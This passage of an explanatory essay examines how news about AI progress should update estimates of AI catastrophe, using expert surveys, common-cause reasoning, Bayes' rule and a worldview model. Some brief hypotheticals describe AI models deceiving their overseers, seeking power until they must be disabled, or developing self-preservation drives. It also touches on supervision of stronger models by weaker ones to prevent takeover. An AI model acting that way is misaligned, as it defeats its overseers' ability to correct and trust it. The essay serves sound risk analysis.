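# Which evidence about AI progress should change estimates of AI catastrophe

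## Why short timelines and high catastrophe estimates go together

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually estimate when machines will be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and how likely such machines are to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Those who expect very capable AI within a few years tend to think a catastrophe fairly likely, while those who expect it late in the century, or never, tend to dismiss the danger.

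News that bears on when advanced AI will arrive comes out almost weekly, such as a new chip factory, a cancelled data centre, or a model that does something no earlier model could do. Whether any of it should also change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on why short timelines and high catastrophe estimates go together.

### Timelines, catastrophe estimates and worldviews

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI able to do most human cognitive work will arrive. People often quote only the year by which they give even odds, which leaves out the rest of the distribution. In the expert survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey's definition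 of AGI is roughly an affordable commercial system that beats strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If AGI does arrive, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because the 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (80% × 50%).

The choice of event matters as much as the choice of percentile. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their pooled forecast in autumn 2023 gave a 50% chance of machines matching humans at all tasks by 2047, and at all occupations by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although the events sound nearly the same.

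A *catastrophe estimate*, nicknamed "P(doom)", is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction, or a comparable disaster, by a stated date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by public figures from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread exists because people define "doom" differently, as existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

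Some of it also comes from question wording. Grace and colleagues asked respondents three versions of the extinction question. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group considered the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI and gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable than the broad one. The third version added a hundred-year deadline, and the median was 5% again. A gap of a few points between two people's estimates may therefore mean very little.

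A *worldview* is a set of general beliefs about how AI systems become capable and how controllable they are, from which more specific forecasts follow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers clustered into two worldviews. Experts with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, people will always be able to switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. Experts with the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, and think a sufficiently advanced system will develop drives towards self-preservation and control whether or not anyone wants it to.

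### How strong is the correlation?

The evidence that short timelines and high catastrophe estimates go together is stronger when comparing groups than when comparing people within a group. Field asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers tended to reject both the statement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" (averaging 1.86) and the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57). Academics averaged 3.18 and 3.27.

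That is suggestive, though only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship, and the first statement mixes a claim about distance with one about worry. Field also reports a strong correlation between "timelines" and views on risk. This doesn't settle the matter, because his timelines are the dates at which respondents *want* AGI, and people who fear AGI will want it later.

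Other comparisons between groups also link shorter timelines with higher risk estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) tended to doubt both high risks and fast progress. Among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, those who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. But on a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5% for every region.

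Selection into AI safety work could by itself produce some of the correlation between short timelines and high catastrophe estimates. Someone who expects AI in 2150, or expects it to be harmless, has little reason to make a career of AI safety. Safety researchers will therefore tend to expect AI sooner and rate its risk higher than everybody else does, even if the two beliefs are unrelated in the wider population.

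The link is hard to find in that wider population. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) spot-checked three pairs of questions from the 2022 edition of the same researcher survey. One pair compared the probability of extinction through loss of control with the probability of human-level AI within ten years. None of the pairs looked correlated to him, though he gives no coefficients. He was unsure whether this meant that respondents had reasoned carefully about each question or that they had no picture of the subject at all.

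Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that expecting AI sooner doesn't strongly raise people's estimates of catastrophe. The even-odds date for human-level performance on all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Yet the extinction estimates hardly changed. For extinction from AI advances, the median stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. For extinction through loss of control, the median stayed at 10% and the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. But the two surveys had different respondents, and ChatGPT's release and a surge of government interest in AI safety came between them, which may have pushed the estimates down.

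The correlation looks real among people who have taken sides on AI risk but weak or absent among AI researchers at large, and any explanation has to account for both findings.

### Less time, one worldview, or a mood

The most obvious explanation is that short timelines leave less time to prepare. If AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2050, researchers have twenty fewer years to learn how to make it safe, and legislatures have twenty fewer to regulate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated a 2% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year span this century if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists cited the shorter time to adapt. But the rapid scenario also assumes much more capable AI than the slow one, so the fivefold difference reflects more than speed.

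Short timelines also raise catastrophe estimates because those estimates have deadlines. If powerful AI arrives in 2095, it has only five years to cause a catastrophe before 2100. An earlier arrival raises the estimate even if each year with powerful AI is no more dangerous. The *direct effect* is the part of the risk that changes when AI arrives earlier or later and everything else about it stays the same.

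Another explanation is that both estimates come from a person's prior view of what AI is, rather than the timeline producing the catastrophe estimate. Someone who believes that general ability emerges from simple learning methods, once companies run them on enough data and hardware, will expect powerful AI early, because companies can buy hardware. They will also expect trouble controlling it, because nobody designed its abilities or goals piece by piece. Someone who thinks that intelligence needs dozens of separate insights will expect a long wait, and will also expect engineers to understand each part by the time the whole system works.

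It is easy to find views in which the same mechanism makes powerful AI arrive early and makes it dangerous. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an "AI 2027 worldview", named after a well-known scenario, in which automated AI research brings a surge in ability and, with it, a range of risks to humanity. In the 2023 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, worried experts and sceptical forecasters gave almost identical chances of powerful AI by 2100 (88% and 90%) but very different chances of existential catastrophe (20% and 0.12%). The two groups also differed in basic assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes.

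*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises, then looks for where opposing chains contradict each other. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each breakthrough, as they have in the past, while Yampolskiy holds that there is no second attempt after an existential failure.

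The worldview explanation predicts this pattern, in which disagreement about speed goes with disagreement about danger. But these could also be two separate disagreements that happen to coincide in two people. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold the premises they do.

The last explanation is that people may have a general feeling about how badly things will go, and base their answers to every question about AI on it. Heninger calls this a "general factor of doom" and relates it to two known biases: the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a thing colours every other judgement of it, and mood affiliation, in which people respond to the mood of an argument and ignore its content. Correlated answers to unrelated questions would be evidence for this explanation. For example, how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to design a law governing AI research are fairly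 separate questions, so if the same people are gloomy about both, mood is a serious possibility. Heninger admits that his own evidence that AI safety researchers answer this way was a vague impression.

All of these explanations can be partly true of the same person. A worldview and a mood can each influence both a person's timeline and their catastrophe estimate. But a worldview includes claims about AI that evidence can support or undermine. A discovery about AI should not change the catastrophe estimate through the forecaster's mood, because a mood is a fact about the forecaster rather than about AI.

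### The barometer and the storm

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the general rule for such cases in *The Direction of Time* (1956). When two things occur together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, there is a *common cause*: a single factor that produces both. In symbols, A and B are correlated when

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

A common cause C makes A more probable and makes B more probable, and among cases that are alike with respect to C the correlation vanishes:

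P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where the bar means "given that". The same equation holds among the cases where C is absent. Reichenbach's term for this is that C *screens off* A from B.

The standard illustration is a barometer. Its needle falls before storms but doesn't cause them; low air pressure causes both. Suppose that pressure is low on one day in five. On those days, the needle falls 90% of the time and a storm follows 60% of the time. On other days, the figures are 10% and 5%. Storms then come on 16% of all days but on 43% of days when the needle has fallen, so a fallen needle is good evidence that a storm is coming.

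For someone who has measured the pressure directly and found it low, the chance of a storm is 60% wherever the needle points, because the needle adds no information once the pressure is known. If somebody instead opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger, the chance of a storm is still 16%, even though the needle is low.

If short timelines and high catastrophe estimates go together because both follow from a worldview in which AI is easy to build and hard to control, then an early arrival date can be evidence for that worldview. But when a war closes chip factories or a subsidy opens them, the resulting change in the date isn't evidence about how easy AI is to build or control, so this explanation gives no reason to change the catastrophe estimate.

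The analogy fails in one respect, because a needle cannot make it rain, whereas AI's early arrival may itself cause harm by leaving less time to prepare. To the extent that it does, worldview will not fully screen off timelines from catastrophe estimates, and two people with the same worldview but different dates should still give different estimates. One could test this by grouping forecasters by worldview and checking whether their dates still predict their estimates within each group. Field's two clusters are unsuitable for this test because the "tool" cluster is defined partly by the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so grouping people by cluster already groups them by their catastrophe estimates.

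### Bayes' rule in odds form

The barometer numbers also show how to work out the *size* of an update. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence). Dividing this by the corresponding expression for the hypothesis being false cancels P(evidence).

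The odds that pressure is low today start at 1 to 4, and then the needle falls. It falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the new odds are 9 to 4. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 9/13, or about 69%. Storms come on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, so the chance of a storm is 69% × 60% + 31% × 5%, or 43%, the same figure as before.

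The same calculation applies when someone pushes the needle down with a finger. A person who means to do that will do it in any weather, so a low needle is equally probable under low pressure and under normal pressure. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds of low pressure stay at 1 to 4 and the probability of a storm stays at 16%. However far the needle moves, the movement is evidence only if one hypothesis makes it more probable than the other does.

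The same arithmetic applies to news about AI, with a worldview in place of the air pressure and a catastrophe in place of the storm. But nobody can look up the likelihood ratios for AI news, and much of that news mixes readings with pushes. If a common cause explains the correlation between short timelines and high catastrophe estimates, which news should move the catastrophe estimate?

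## Building the model and sorting the evidence

The answer depends on how much of a person's catastrophe estimate comes from their worldview and how much from the arrival date itself. A small probability model can separate the two. The model below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A model with two worldviews

In worldview H, general ability comes easily from scaling (training larger models on more data with more hardware), and the resulting systems are hard to direct. In worldview L, both claims are false. The forecaster gives each worldview a 50% chance.

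The arrival date also depends on resources such as chips, money and energy. These have a 70% chance of being plentiful and a 30% chance of being tight, whichever worldview is true. "Early" means that AI able to do most human cognitive work exists by 2040, and "late" covers every other case, including never.

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worldview | 50% | 50% |
| Early arrival if resources are plentiful | 80% | 20% |
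| Early arrival if resources are tight | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if arrival is early | 25% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if arrival is late | 20% | 2% |

To get the chance of early arrival under each worldview, average over resources:

H: 70% × 80% + 30% × 50% = 71%

L: 70% × 20% + 30% × 10% = 17%

Each worldview has a 50% chance, so the overall chance of early arrival is half of 71% plus half of 17%, or 44%. Halving the chance of a date under a worldview gives the probability of that combination of worldview and date. Multiplying this probability by the chance of catastrophe in that combination gives its contribution to the total chance of catastrophe.

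| Combination | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, early | 35.5% | 25% | 8.875% |
| H, late | 14.5% | 20% | 2.900% |
| L, early | 8.5% | 3% | 0.255% |
| L, late | 41.5% | 2% | 0.830% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.86% |

The baseline catastrophe estimate is therefore 12.9%. The estimate given early arrival is the two early rows' combined contribution divided by the probability of early arrival: 9.13% ÷ 44% = 20.8%. The same calculation for the late rows gives 3.73% ÷ 56% = 6.7%. Someone with these beliefs thinks AI is about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives by 2040 as if it arrives later.

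### Where the threefold gap comes from

The forecaster is more worried in the early case mainly because they now think AI is more likely to be hard to direct, so most of that gap is not due to haste. H made early arrival much more probable than L did, so learning that AI came early raises the probability of H from 50% to 81% (35.5 ÷ 44), while learning that it came late lowers it to 26%.

We can isolate the direct effect by holding the worldviews at 50% each and changing only the date. The estimate is then 14% for early arrival (the average of 25% and 3%) and 11% for late arrival (the average of 20% and 2%), so the direct effect accounts for 3 points of the 14-point gap. The direct effect grows with the probability of H, because the date matters more under H. It is about 2 points at 26% H and about 4 at 81%.

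The distinction matters for anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. A law that delays AI past 2040 doesn't make AI easier to direct, so in this model it adds about 3 points of safety rather than 14. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how soon people should want AI that far exceeds human ability, with safety progress as one of the inputs. Such a calculation needs the direct effect of delay on safety.

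The share of the gap that comes from the worldview also depends on how sure the forecaster already was. Someone who already gives H 90% would say 24% for early arrival and 16% for late. They have less left to learn about which worldview is right, so the direct effect makes up about half of this smaller gap.

### How large is the direct effect?

The baseline assumes that extra time helps only a little under H, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%. Suppose instead that it reduces the chance to 10%. The "H, late" row then contributes 1.45% rather than 2.9%, and the baseline estimate falls to 11.4%. The estimate given early arrival is still 20.8%, but the estimate given late arrival drops to 4.1%. With the worldviews held at 50% each, the estimates are 14% for early arrival and 6% for late, so the direct effect of the date is 8 points, almost half of the nearly 17-point gap.

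Few people have tried to put a number on this. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. He then guesses that each year of research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) removes about one percentage point, in effect assuming that the problem would take fifty years to solve. He expects the easy discoveries to come first, which would slow progress, but he also expects more researchers to join and their work to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls at a constant rate.

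If H's 25% risk also falls in a straight line to zero over fifty years, it drops by half a percentage point per year. A twenty-year delay would then leave a 15% risk, midway between the baseline's 20% and the variant's 10%. McAleese calls his figures very uncertain, and they are little more than a considered guess, but they suggest that the baseline's direct effect is somewhat small.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons on both sides. Later arrival leaves time for more safety researchers and more knowledge. Takeoff, the climb from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, would probably also be slower. A slower takeoff would help because the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and this supervision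 works less well when ability jumps quickly.

On the other hand, today's methods may be unusually safe. Current models learn from human writing and understand human values well, whereas a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from today's methods, but a long delay could bring in more dangerous ones. In that case, H's figure for late arrival should be above 25%. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

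But not all of that lower risk is a direct effect. One of Forethought's reasons for expecting a slower takeoff is a common cause. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. A chip shortage would delay AI without making improvements harder to find, so it would not slow takeoff in this way. A forecaster who includes the benefit of the slower takeoff from difficult improvements in the direct effect, and also has a worldview about how easily AI gains ability, will count that benefit twice.

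In the model, resources also affect the chance of catastrophe only by changing the date. But McAleese argues that if powerful hardware becomes cheap and abundant before anyone knows how to build superintelligence with it (a "hardware overhang"), more organisations will be able to build it, including some that can't afford a safety team, and the race between them will be worse. A forecaster who finds this persuasive needs separate estimates of the chance of catastrophe when resources are plentiful and when they are scarce.

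### Which beliefs belong in the worldview

A belief belongs in the worldview if it bears on both the date and the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 study of worried experts and sceptical forecasters, list four expectations that drove the disagreement:

- how long it will take until AI far exceeds people in every relevant domain
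- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The expectation about how long advanced AI will take depends on resources and the "easy from scaling" half of H. The expectation about goals is close to the "hard to direct" half. But whether an advanced AI could kill everyone has little to do with when it arrives. Two people could share worldview H and disagree completely about that, or about how competent governments are, and their disagreement belongs in the model's two catastrophe rows. Someone who thinks humanity is very hard to wipe out might replace H's 25% and 20% with 5% and 4%.

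Some of the differences Rosenberg and colleagues found extend beyond AI. The worried group put more trust in many-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. Beliefs like these may well influence a person's estimates of both the date and the danger, but no single piece of AI news is strong evidence for or against them. It is better to treat them as reasons for a person's starting probabilities than as part of H or L.

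A common alternative is to skip worldviews and multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises. One version, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses three premises: that it becomes feasible to build a certain kind of advanced AI, that a version that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than a power-seeking one that still looks attractive to use, and that the power-seeking versions would disempower humanity once deployed. The product is about 5%. This estimate excludes other routes to disaster, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people. In the model above, those routes belong in the catastrophe rows and are one reason L's figures aren't zero.

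A chain of premises is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, but people can go wrong when they update it. Someone who reads about a breakthrough may raise the probability that advanced AI is feasible and leave the other premises alone. This assumes that the breakthrough is not evidence about control, which is right if it came from a larger budget but wrong if it showed that general ability emerges without anyone designing it. A forecaster who uses explicit worldviews has to decide which of these explanations applies.

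### Easy scaling and hard control can come apart

H and L cover only two of the four possible combinations. Someone might think that scaling easily produces general ability and that the resulting systems are easy to direct, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Someone else might think that scaling today's models won't produce general ability, and that whatever does will be very hard to control.

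Some people hold this last view. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI will be a different type from today's and that, without a conceptual breakthrough, it will pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* agrees with optimists that language models show no sign of containing a hidden schemer, but it concludes that language models are not on the way to AGI, rather than that AGI will be safe. In the two-worldview model, good behaviour by language models can only count as evidence for L. If this third view is added, the same behaviour may be weak evidence of how dangerous AGI will be.

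The mixed views are not rare, either. Of the experts Field surveyed, 51% agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. So at least 24% expected such drives without agreeing that existing methods are enough. Field's two clusters mostly concern control and risk, and neither definition includes the belief that existing methods can produce AGI. Experts who agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about were less likely to agree that existing methods can produce it (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (0.33), but correlations of that size account for only about a tenth of the variation in answers.

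How much early arrival should change the estimate depends on how closely easy scaling is linked to difficulty of control. Suppose the arrival date depends only on whether scaling works easily, and the danger depends only on whether the systems are hard to direct (apart from the direct effect), with the same percentages as before. If the two claims are always true or false together, this is the original model, and the chance of catastrophe is 20.8% given early arrival and 6.7% given late arrival. If the claims are unrelated and each has a 50% chance of being true, early arrival is no evidence about control, so only the direct effect remains and the figures become 14% and 11%.

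As an intermediate case, suppose there is a 75% chance that control is hard if scaling works easily and a 25% chance if it doesn't. The figures are then 17.4% and 8.8%, a twofold gap rather than a threefold one. So anyone who uses the two-worldview model should be able to explain why easy scaling makes control harder, for instance because nobody designs a scaled-up system's goals piece by piece. Field's correlations can't establish that link, because they describe how beliefs correlate across people, whereas the model depends on one person's judgement of how the two claims are related in the world.

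How much influence to give resources is also a choice. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older scenario, associated especially with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. On that view, a chip shortage would cause little delay, so the 80% and 50% in the model should be nearly equal.

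### "By 2100" and "ever"

Some of the direct effect may come from the deadline rather than from the extra time to prepare. Suppose that under H powerful AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives, that extra research doesn't help at all, and that in a fifth of the late cases AI arrives after 2100 or too close to it for the catastrophe to happen by then. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is then 80% × 25% = 20%, which is the model's figure for late arrival. The delay lowers the figure from 25% to 20% only by moving some catastrophes past 2100, without making AI any safer.

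If the question is whether AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe, and AI does arrive eventually, those cases count again. H's figure is 25% whether AI arrives early or late. If L's is likewise 3% either way, the baseline rises from 12.9% to 14%, and the estimate given late arrival rises from 6.7% to 8.7%. The direct effect is now zero, so news that only delays AI would lower this person's "by 2100" estimate but not their "ever" estimate.

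How much the deadline matters depends on when the danger occurs. McAleese separates step risks, which come all at once around an event, from state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, such as having large nuclear arsenals. He treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk. If he is right, the deadline mostly excludes cases where superintelligence arrives after 2100. If the danger builds up year by year, each year of delay also leaves one less year of danger before the deadline, so the deadline accounts for more of the direct effect.

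The period a forecast covers can greatly change a sceptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion. The worried group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40% and 30%, but that question also covered milder disasters, such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, so the longer period explains only part of the convergence. The groups also disagreed about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. A sceptic who expects that to happen in 2450 will put most of the danger after 2100. If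 they came to expect it in 2060 instead, their estimate for this century might rise a lot, even if they still thought AI no harder to control than before.

A forecaster can choose either end date but has to use the same one before and after the news. An advantage of 2100 is that the main studies of conditional forecasts use it.

### Sorting the evidence

With the model written down, sorting a piece of news means working out which of its numbers should change. Three questions do most of the work:

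1. What produced the surprise?
2. How probable had each worldview made it?
3. Does it bear on resources, on the worldview, on both, or on catastrophe directly?

A headline that doesn't give the cause isn't enough to go on, because very different events can produce the same headline. Suppose an AI company cancels a large data centre. If the local grid couldn't supply the electricity, the cancellation is resource evidence. If the company cancelled because its newest model used ten times the computing power of the last one and was hardly any better, the cancellation is a sign of a result that was more likely under L than under H.

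People often ask only whether news *fits* a worldview, not how probable that worldview had made it, and almost anything can be made to fit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which defends a rival to the view that superintelligence is coming, finds it strange that readers moved towards its side after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them, and questions how reliable their evidence can have been if a single product shifted their view of where AI is going. Disappointing releases happen under H too, because companies misjudge prices and launch dates. If H gave such a release a 30% chance and L gave it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be only 4 to 3 in favour of L.

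According to the same guide, opposed worldviews can each look like a tautology to the people who hold them. People can check for this by assigning a probability to each possible outcome under their worldview. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so a worldview that made a great leap very likely must have made a flop unlikely. Someone who would have counted either outcome as confirmation hasn't yet worked out what their worldview predicts.

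Which part of the model to change depends on what the news is about. Resource evidence changes the 70% and 30%, and worldview evidence changes the two 50%s. Some news changes both. For example, a cheaper training method brings AI closer and may also show that general ability is easier to reach than L implies. Other news changes the catastrophe rows. If the major powers agreed to inspect advanced AI systems and could reliably shut them down, H's 25% would be too high, even though AI might be just as hard to direct as before.

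Forecasters' judgements partly agree with this sorting. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight highly skilled forecasters how the answers to various questions would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate, averaged over the possible answers. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum possible, while one about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%.

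That order matches the model, but a low score can also mean that the forecasters thought restrictions were unlikely, not that they would learn little from them. And a question about revenue from deep learning, the method behind today's AI, scored 1.68%, slightly more than one about an AI that seeks power so persistently that its developers have to disable it (1.59%). Revenue seems to be evidence about resources because it pays for chips. It may also be evidence of general ability, because customers pay more for systems that can do more, so here too the forecaster has to ask what produced the number.

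The table sorts some typical kinds of news, assuming that the stated cause is the whole cause.

| News | What produced it | Which worldview made it more probable | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake closes a major chip factory for a year | Geology | Neither | Resources |
| A government restricts chip exports during a trade dispute | Politics | Neither | Resources |
| AI investment falls because interest rates rise | The cost of borrowing | Neither | Resources |
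| AI investment falls because larger models barely beat smaller ones | Weak returns from scaling | L | Both |
| A larger model acquires useful skills that nobody trained it for | Scaling | H | Worldview, mainly the claim that scaling works easily |
| A new training method needs a tenth of the hardware | A discovery about learning | H, perhaps slightly | Both |
| AI systems take over much of the work of AI research | More general models, and money to run them | H | Both |
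| Models from several companies deceive their overseers despite training against it | The way training shapes goals | H | Worldview, mainly the claim that AI is hard to direct |
| Developers correct bad behaviour, and it stays corrected in new situations | Training methods that generalise well | L | Worldview, mainly the claim that AI is hard to direct |
| The major powers agree to inspect advanced AI and can shut it down | Diplomacy | Neither | Catastrophe directly |
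| An AI system causes mass deaths and governments respond badly | Failures of control and of government | H | Worldview, and catastrophe directly |

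## Chip shortages, export controls and investment swings

Suppose the forecaster with worldviews H and L learns that chips, money and energy will be tight for years to come because of something unrelated to AI, such as a war. Both worldviews made the war equally probable, so each stays at 50%. Only the figures for tight resources now apply, and the chance of early arrival falls from 44% to 30%, the average of H's 50% and L's 10%. The chances of catastrophe under each worldview are:

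H: 50% × 25% + 50% × 20% = 22.5%

L: 10% × 3% + 90% × 2% = 2.1%

The average falls from 12.9% before the news to 12.3%. A shock that removes nearly a third of the chance of early arrival therefore lowers the catastrophe estimate by about 0.6 percentage points.

Someone who estimates the risk from its correlation with timing gets a different answer. They take their estimates of 20.8% if AI comes early and 6.7% if it comes late, and reweight them to get 30% × 20.8% + 70% × 6.7% = 10.9%. That fall of 2 points is more than three times too large. The 6.7% is right for someone who knows only that AI came late. Using it here has the same effect as cutting the probability of H from 50% to 42%, and a war is no reason to do that.

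If extra time helps more, so that H's risk for late arrival is 10% rather than 20%, the same news lowers the estimate from 11.4% to 9.8%. The shortcut gives 9.1%. Its error is smaller than before because more of the gap in risk between early and late arrival is a direct effect.

A known shortage also changes what later news means. If AI hasn't arrived by 2040 despite plentiful resources, the probability of H drops to 20%. If resources were tight, it drops only to 36%, because the shortage explains much of the delay.

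### How much delay a shortage causes

Real shortages are milder than the one in the example, and a forecaster using the model needs a rough estimate of how much they delay AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay in AI's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while AI companies' computing power ("compute") also grew exponentially.

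In their model, ability depends on the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves when researchers run experiments, which need compute too, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Steady progress in algorithms therefore requires steady growth in experiments. Combining these assumptions with the two historical trends gives a simple rule:

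growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute.

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. A check of this rule compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the rule's assumptions hold, time horizon should rise with training compute at the same rate in both families. A single slope fitted fairly well, although the largest models did slightly worse than predicted and two families are a small sample.

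They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On this projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 rather than 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

Delays of that length could account for much of the model's drop from 44% to 30%. But the rule assumes that algorithmic progress is limited only by experiments, not by the number of researchers. If AI systems can do the research, algorithms might keep improving quickly without more chips, a possibility Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted a milder effect, with extra investment in algorithms partly making up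 for limits on compute.

On an intermediate view, software progress depends on both labour and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving research compute then leaves progress at 73% of its former speed (0.5^0.45). He applies the formula to an estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Once he accounts for the company's growing research compute, AI's share falls below half.

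Evidence from Anthropic seems at first to make chips less important. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies use this measure to set limits on their own progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of those set new performance records.

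*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post by 机器之心, gives Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) all use it. So a compute shortage could delay the next model even if it didn't affect the final training run, because developers could test fewer ideas.

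Late in AI development, even large losses of compute may delay progress by only months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the progress from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and each gain in ability speeds up further research. At full speed, this progress takes about 18 months. With half as much compute throughout, the same equations give about 22 months.

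The estimated effect of deliberate cuts is similar. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit the share of their compute that they use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute this way. The paper's rough estimate is that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. That cap would cut the example company's research compute by about three quarters, and an accidental shortage would have to be very severe to do the same.

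### The shocks of 2026

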